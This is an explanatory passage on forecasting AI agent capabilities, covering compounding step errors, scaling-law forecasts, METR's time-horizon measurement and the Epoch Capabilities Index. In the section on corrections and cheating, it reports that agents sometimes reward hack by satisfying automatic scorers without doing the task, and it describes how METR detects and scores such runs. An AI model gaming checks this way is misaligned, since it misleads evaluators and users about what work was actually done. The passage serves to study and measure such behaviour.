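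A steady doubling of task length therefore looks like a slowdown on a test of single steps. A model with a step accuracy of 50% completes a one-step task half the time. To complete tasks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps at the same rate, it needs step accuracies of 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 points, and the last requires about two. Ordinary tests may miss later gains altogether, because the difference between 99.8% and 99.9% is one error in a thousand steps, far fewer than the mistakes in many answer keys.

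The compounding of errors across steps does not by itself explain how more training compute would lead to longer tasks. With the published Chinchilla constants, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove. If errors per step fell in the same proportion, which nobody has shown, that increase would double the feasible task length. For the time horizon to double every four to seven months, training compute would then have to grow a hundredfold in each such period, which is implausible. So either errors per step fall much faster than pretraining loss, or most of the growth in time horizon comes from other sources, such as reinforcement learning and inference compute.

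### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues then measured how long models can keep carrying out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. Each turn, the prompt listed one or more words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task needs no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, so nearly all failures are in execution.

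Open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters were first given one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but larger models kept going correctly for many more turns than smaller ones. By the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the tasks. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would not have happened until turn 69. The error rate was therefore not constant, and the models became less accurate as the task went on.

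The growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could cause this decline. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record was perfect, so length played a part. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled an error-free record of 100 turns almost perfectly but still got worse when the record contained errors.

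Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations. Another is that the conversation leaves out the model's earlier reasoning, so the model starts each turn afresh. For models without such reasoning, deleting earlier turns reduced the problem, while telling them to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

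Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six steps. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each model had a constant error rate, GPT-5's result would correspond to 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's to 99.81%. A difference of about 0.18 percentage points per step would then explain why GPT-5 completed eighteen times as many steps.

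These numbers come from a bookkeeping task that an agent with a terminal could hand to a short program. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. An agent on a real project chooses among many actions, may follow any of several good plans, and can often notice a mistake and undo it. Their scoring gave no credit for such repairs. The simple formula can therefore overestimate how long a task a model can complete if the model gets worse as it goes on, and underestimate it if the model corrects itself. The researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including online shopping and household tasks in a simulated environment, so the decline is not limited to adding numbers.

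### OpenAI's forecast of coding scores

The GPT-4 project produced an early forecast of task success as well as the forecast of loss. HumanEval is a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how often it would solve them, based on models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The researchers fitted the formula

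$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants, and the average runs over a group of problems. The logarithm undoes the compounding. In the model of the ten-token answer, the negative logarithm of accuracy equals $n\ell$, which falls as smoothly as the loss.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI shows in a chart, was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

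OpenAI's pass-rate forecast is good evidence for the same reason as the loss forecast, but the method works only where small models succeed at least occasionally. OpenAI estimated each pass rate from many attempts and included only problems that every model solved at least once. This excludes the abilities that small models seem to lack completely, which are the ones forecasters most want to predict. OpenAI also noted that performance on a single problem in the set may get worse with scale.

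OpenAI also gave an example of a skill that remained hard to predict, a test called Hindsight Neglect. It asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the prompt begins with worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The question that follows breaks the pattern, for instance with a foolish bet that paid off, so a model that has learned from the examples to judge by the outcome will get it wrong. Earlier models did worse on this test as they grew larger, and extending that trend would have led to a still lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI does not report having registered a forecast for the test, so the reversal was not a failed prediction of its own.

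### Predicting agent scores from other tests

A forecaster can predict test scores from other test scores instead of from compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They found that three combined scores explained about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% by itself.

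Their method has two parts. For a model with combined scores $S$, the error rate $E$ on a harder task follows an S-shaped curve, and within each model family $f$ the combined scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $C$:

$$\ln\frac{E}{1-E} \approx \beta \cdot S + \alpha \qquad\qquad S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

The vector $\beta$ weights each combined score by how much it matters for the task, and $\alpha$ shifts the curve. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. These constants let Ruan and colleagues put models from many developers on one curve. With more points, some of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had reported became steep but smooth curves, and results from models barely better than chance were enough to predict the rise. The team published its formulas in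 May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1-405B. The predictions for these tasks held up.

The same approach also worked on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. A curve fitted without the top 10% of models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, accurately predicted those models' scores. Programming ability had a large weight in both fits.

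The evidence for agents is more limited than the evidence for ordinary tests, because it comes from a few strong models, total scores over many tasks, and simple agent programs from 2024. The prediction of GPT-4's agent score also used GPT-4's own results on ordinary tests. Predicting the agent score of a model that does not yet exist would require first predicting its results on those tests from compute, which is uncertain.

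*PACE* (2026) examines whether a well-chosen selection of questions from cheaper tests could replace SWE-bench, an expensive agent evaluation, since those tests also measure the planning, coding and checking that SWE-bench requires. This would save money, but it couldn't predict how a model will perform before that model exists.

Another problem is that scores on open-ended tasks do not keep a stable meaning as an agent uses more compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) replaces them with Elo ratings, which are used in chess and depend only on who beats whom. The best of ten independent attempts beats one further attempt ten times out of eleven, and those odds of ten to one correspond to a difference of 400 points. Making more attempts and keeping the best therefore gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task. An agent that gains less than this by working longer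 would do better to start over. Elo ratings give agents a measure as regular as loss, but they only compare attempts with one another and do not measure whether the best one is good enough to use.

### Tasks that do not follow the loss

Other researchers try to predict task scores directly from pretraining loss. In the best case, plotting the score against a simple transformation of the loss gives a straight line. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported such lines, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit a curve, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

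The choice of test text also matters, because models trained on different collections of text can only be compared by measuring their loss on a common text. When Lourie and colleagues made one such comparison, which collection seemed to give better results on a question-answering test depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on program code. Small changes in procedure had similar effects. Of ten tasks that appeared in two studies, three followed different patterns in each. A test of common sense gave a clean line in one study and an up-and-down curve in the other, which had offered fewer answer choices.

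The 39% figure does not apply directly to frontier agents, because it comes from one collection of research models and standard question sets. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may remove some of the irregularity. Some of it came from covering too narrow a range of models. A reading test that showed no trend in one study showed a clearer one in another that covered a wider range of losses. Still, the result means that a scaling law can't be assumed for a task where nobody has checked it.

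*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found loss to be a much better guide when models share the same pretraining data. Such models have corresponding abilities if their pretraining loss is the same, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This helps a laboratory that compares designs on fixed data. It helps much less with a record such as OpenAI's, which covers several generations of models, because developers also change the data.

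### Which predictions are reliable

Predictions work best for broad results and for models that resemble those already measured. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score developers can usually reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted these limits to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models within the limit was less than two percentage points from the expected share. In mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising, so a forecast from compute alone would have been too low. Even the limits that held up show only what a good developer can achieve, so they can't predict a particular model's score.

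Forecasters can also predict scores on a single task a short way ahead if they have its earlier scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict later accuracy from past accuracy and the losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for the usual S-shaped formula. But the method needs past results that already contain some signal, so it can't be expected to help with a skill on which every model so far has scored zero. Its data also came from open models, not frontier agents.

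Averages are easier to predict because irregularities on separate tasks partly cancel out. Suppose there are 100 skills, and each jumps from failure to success at a different level of compute. If the levels are evenly spread, the average score rises in a nearly straight line, even though each skill improves abruptly. A forecaster could predict with some confidence that the next tenfold increase in compute will add about 20 skills, but not which ones. If the remaining skills are much harder, or need something that more compute does not supply, the line flattens without warning.

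Forecasts about agents combine predictions about average performance with predictions about specific skills. The evidence supports predicting that, for the next generation or so, models will succeed on a larger share of tasks like those in existing benchmarks. It is harder to predict when an agent will be able to manage a month-long research project, because that is a specific skill and current models have few successes at that length to extrapolate from. Forecasters can't derive the date from the loss curve or the arithmetic of compounding.

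## How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters can't derive the length of tasks that AI agents can complete from the loss curve, so METR measures it directly. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people on a collection of tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and calculated each model's horizon from the results. The calculation doesn't use a model's size, training compute or release date, though METR uses release dates afterwards to place the results on its chart.

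### From timed tasks to a success curve

The first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA contains very short software tasks, HCAST contains longer ones in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench contains research engineering problems. The easiest tasks take a person a few seconds. Lee reports that one of the harder ones, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics chips, takes a programmer about eight hours. Each task comes with written instructions and an automatic scorer that marks each attempt as a pass or fail.

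METR then needs a baseline time for each task. It pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, to work as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the other times, which limits the influence of one slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from its own quality checks.

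Discarding failed attempts shortens the average time, because it removes people who might have finished with more time. METR still thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert needs, because its contractors know much less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers.

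Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Staff adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks, then run the agent on a separate set of test tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model made about eight attempts per task, though METR has since said that it usually runs six. Each attempt has a time limit and a token limit.

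The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. For each model, METR uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no result depends on another quantity:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the baseline time and $p(t)$ is the model's probability of success on a task of that length. The fraction on the left is the odds of success, so a success rate of 80% means odds of four to one. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable model. The logarithm of the odds falls by $\beta$ each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fit the results. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one problem count less than twenty unrelated problems.

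To find the horizon for a success rate $s$, METR sets $p(t)$ equal to $s$ and solves for $t$:

$$H_s = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)/\beta}$$

At a 50% success rate, the odds are one to one and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. METR repeats the calculation many times on randomly redrawn task families, tasks and runs, and uses the spread of the results to get a 95% confidence interval.

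The logistic curve is a convenient choice, not a theory of how agents fail. A reader commenting on Goel's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that many other curves fit the results reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend in the horizon.

### A worked example

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings. Over that distance the logarithm of the odds falls from $\ln 4$, or 1.386, to zero, so

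$$\beta = \frac{1.386}{3.42} = 0.405 \qquad\qquad \alpha = 0.405 \times \log_2 289 = 3.31$$

Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a third. For a 16-hour (960-minute) task, the logarithm of the odds is −0.70, which corresponds to a success rate of 33%. For a 5-minute task, it is 2.37, or 91%. Because the success rate declines gradually, a model with a horizon of almost five hours can be expected to complete some much longer tasks and fail some much shorter ones.

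These percentages are averages over tasks, and success on a single task is often close to all or nothing. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original suite was a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found the same pattern across all the models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and task length alone determined the chance of success. An agent that has failed a task is therefore less likely to succeed on another try than a 50% success rate suggests.

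The 80% horizon is less trustworthy than the 50% one. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) explains that a curve with only two constants cannot fit the short and the long tasks separately, so a model that improves on the hardest tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. Suppose another model had the same 50% horizon as Opus 4.5 but succeeded on only 20% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 33% for Opus 4.5. Its worse performance on long tasks alone would make its curve steeper and give it an 80% horizon of 87 minutes, compared with 27 for Opus 4.5.

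METR said a more flexible curve would be better, and that it had treated the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) uses a different statistical model and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Forecasters who prefer the 80% horizon because it seems closer to commercial standards are therefore relying on a weaker measurement.

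### What a horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes a person, so METR warns against concluding that an agent can work for two hours without help. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one attempt instead of developing it by trial and error.

METR also counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into shorter ones. An example is repairing a complicated system in which every repair exposes a new fault, and the person or agent has to remember what they have already tried. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work.

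METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a horizon does not apply to all intellectual work of the same length. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The published values are not a complete record of the best models, because METR has limited staff and skips some releases. In 2026, for example, its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a horizon.

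### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed an explanation for the decline in success on longer tasks. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time, and a single failure ruins the whole attempt. Its chance of still being on track then shrinks in the same way as a radioactive sample. If $h$ is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then

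$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h} \qquad\qquad H_s = h \cdot \log_2\frac{1}{s}$$

In this model, errors compound over minutes of human work, as they would over steps. The 80% horizon is therefore always 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1.4% of it.

For Opus 4.5, a half-life of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR found. The table compares the two curves at other task lengths.

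| Human time for the task | Success rate, METR's logistic curve | Success rate, half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 30 hours | 26% | 1% |

On METR's curve, Opus 4.5 does worse on short tasks and much better on long ones than it would with a constant failure rate. This is evidence against the simplest form of the model, although the 27-minute figure is uncertain. The ratio also differs between models. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, roughly a quarter of the 16 hours METR gave as the lower limit for its 50% horizon. That is closer to Ord's third than Opus 4.5's ratio is.

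Each task could still have a constant failure rate if that rate differs between tasks of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is then 3.2 hours and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, about a fifth as long. The difficult tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths, and the easy ones for most of the successes at long lengths. The split between tasks that GPT-5 always solved and tasks it never solved suggests that failure rates do differ in this way.

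Other data don't settle which curve is better. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's logistic curve with exponential decay in human time on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size.

The choice of curve matters most for users who need near-certain success. Extended to a 99% success rate, the half-life model gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about four minutes, while the logistic curve gives about seven seconds. METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

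### From TH1 to TH2

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or an agent could easily pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

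*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the time horizon estimates using TH2, a task suite introduced in November 2026. TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the technology publication The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on the updated chart, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week.

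The table lists 50% horizons in the order in which the models came out, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | TH2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) | |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) | |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) | |
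| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | about 12 hours (5–66) | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | about a working week |

Time horizons from different task suites are not strictly comparable. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for a later version of GPT-4 by 57%. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but they are generally lower for older models and higher for newer ones, which makes growth since 2023 look faster. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. A change of similar size between TH1.1 and TH2 could account for a good part of the difference between the time horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

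The testing software had a smaller effect. METR ran five models on the same TH1 tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, so the scaffold or the prompts had some effect on their performance. On the new suite, each of the three models METR tested both ways had nearly the same horizon with either program.

### Few long tasks and many estimated times

The horizon is most uncertain for the best models, the ones forecasters care about. To locate the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs both tasks that a model usually fails and tasks it usually completes. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest. The confidence interval for its horizon therefore extends well beyond the longest task. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5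 hours to 8 or 20.

A simple calculation shows why the estimates are so sensitive. Suppose a model completes half of 31 unrelated long tasks. The measured success rate would typically be off by about nine percentage points through chance alone. On a curve as flat as that of Opus 4.5, nine points correspond to almost a full doubling of task length, so an error of that size could nearly halve or nearly double the estimated horizon. The full suite provides more information, which reduces the uncertainty, but some of its tasks are closely related, which increases it again.

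The human times for long tasks are mostly estimates. In TH1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, although experts' estimates made up only 29% of the times in the whole suite. Longer tasks are expensive to time because METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also expects that few experienced programmers would leave their jobs for the weeks it would take. TH2 therefore has to rely heavily on estimates to measure horizons of about a working week. If the experts estimate the long tasks at twice their true length, a measured horizon of 40 hours is really closer to 20.

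An error in the baseline times matters more to a forecaster if it is confined to long tasks than if it affects all tasks equally. If every baseline time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles, and the trend line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. But the horizons of GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 depend mainly on tasks of minutes or a few hours, while those of the newest models depend on tasks of many hours, so inflated times for long tasks alone would make progress look faster than it is.

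Researchers could estimate task lengths from AI results instead of timing humans. *BRIDGE* (2026) inferred the difficulty of METR's tasks from which models solved them, and found that the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty. It then used this relation to estimate human times for tasks from other benchmarks. This method is inexpensive, but using it to measure AI progress would be circular, because a task would count as long if models failed it, and METR would then report that models fail long tasks.

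### Corrections and cheating

Changes in the calculation can also move the horizons. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the constants of a fitted curve from becoming too large. The penalty flattens the curve, and for a model that passes most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction may explain why Becker remembered 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 while METR's page gave about 12 by April. The January values in the table predate the correction.

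Agents sometimes cheat, for example by satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches the runs for it with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

How METR scores runs in which an agent cheats can change the measured horizon considerably. Suppose that on tasks of a given length, an agent succeeds honestly in four runs out of ten, fails in four and cheats in two. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% if it drops those runs, and 60% if it counts them as successes. Each step up multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. On Opus 4.5's curve, the odds fall by the same factor each time task length doubles. If cheating changed the odds by the same factor at every length, an agent with that curve would therefore have a horizon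 of 2.4, 4.8 or 9.6 hours under the three rules, respectively. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work that no user would accept.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) considered what would happen if difficulty for AI differed from human time, and thought this relatively unlikely to move the horizons outside its confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption by replacing the straight line with a flexible one:

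$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The index $j$ stands for a model. The function $f$ converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, and it is the same for all models. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and its only other constraint is that longer tasks can't be easier on average. Fitting this curve showed that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

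They checked this by fitting the flexible curve to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Averaged over all models, it predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 generation. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's original intervals, contrary to METR's expectation. For the strongest models, the two curves were almost identical, so the result changes the earlier horizon estimates more than the latest ones.

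Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score based on its results over the whole suite, without converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, and more closely than the horizons from their own flexible curve did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of the length of task a model can complete. If so, it is more useful for judging whether models are improving steadily than for judging whether a model with a "one week" horizon can complete week-long tasks.

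The link between time and difficulty also has to hold beyond the range where anyone has tested it. The link is strong for METR's software tasks, but on questions about videos, the time humans needed poorly predicted whether a model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight line between time and difficulty should continue for software tasks longer than about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from a week to several months. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon could stall even while models keep improving at the same rate.

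## How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from models' existing benchmark scores, so the index is easy to update and covers mathematics, science and images as well as software. Unlike METR's time horizon, it does not depend on how long tasks take humans. However, its units have no everyday meaning, so a ten-point difference is harder to picture than a two-hour task.

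Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test can track progress from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. These scores would not show which model in each pair is more capable. Many models also have no benchmark in common, because developers and evaluators run different tests.

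### One formula for models and tests

Ho and his co-authors, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100%. The slope depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, the curve is steep, and scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. A mix of easy and hard questions makes the curve shallower, so the benchmark can distinguish models across a wider range of capability.

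The formula resembles item response theory, a method for estimating people's ability from their answers to questions of differing difficulty. That method uses the result on every question, but many benchmarks publish only total scores, so Ho and colleagues used those instead. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to make the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

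The calculation does not use release dates, training compute or the time humans take to complete tasks, so the formula does not guarantee that capabilities will rise steadily when plotted against time.

### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model A was tested only on an easy benchmark, a new model C only on a hard one, and model B on both. Assume for now that both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and set the easy benchmark's difficulty to zero.

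| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | not tested | −1.39 |
| B | 80% | 10% | 1.39 |
| C | not tested | 60% | 3.99 |

Solving the formula for capability gives

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the score. On the easy benchmark, A's 20% gives a capability of $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or −1.39, and B's 80% gives 1.39. B scored only 10% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 2.20 units below that benchmark's difficulty. The difficulty must therefore be 3.58. C's 60% puts it 0.41 units above that, at 3.99. The formula also fills in the missing scores: C would get 98% on the easy benchmark and A less than 1% on the hard one.

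The estimate of C depends heavily on the hard benchmark's slope. If that slope is 2 instead of 1, the distance between B and C falls from 2.60 to 1.30 units, even though every score stays the same. Three models are too few to determine which slope is right. Estimating how steep each curve is requires scores from several models on both benchmarks.

Real models provide the same kind of link. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. Its scores help connect models that can solve only the competition problems with models strong enough for FrontierMath.

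Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where a wide range of difficulties fits about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates these difficulties. A new model that does well on such a benchmark may therefore be rated too highly until more models have been tested on it.

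### The two anchor models and the record scores

Benchmark scores determine only the relative distances between models. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every slope. The scale therefore needs a chosen zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and C in the example were the anchors, A would score 130, C 150 and B about 140.

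The table lists some of the models that held the record when they were released, and uses Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The anchors have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
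| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The ranking of the top models is uncertain because Claude Fable 5's interval includes the central estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). The increase in score from GPT-4 to these models is far larger than the uncertainty in any of their scores.

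OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Epoch AI's trend line, extended to that date, gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 165 to 174 for the next record. A score of 174 would therefore still fit the existing trend, but at about the upper limit of the interval.

### What a point means

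Epoch AI calls the scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That holds only if the S-shaped curve is correct. On an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, a model that improves from 50% to 60% on a benchmark gains 0.41 units, while one that improves from 90% to 99% gains 2.40, almost six times as much. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two improvements count almost equally. Both curves fitted the data about equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.864 for the S-shape and 0.868 for the straight line.

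The choice of curve matters more for a model whose scores are mostly close to 0% or 100% than for one with many scores between about 20% and 80%, where the S-curve is nearly straight. A different curve could stretch one end of the scale without changing the ranking, and a straight trend in ECI might then bend upwards or flatten.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ for this reason. Moving from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as moving from 85 to 100, though both are 15 points. The objection affects claims about whether progress is speeding up, because they require equal distances to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, but it doesn't affect claims about which model scores higher.

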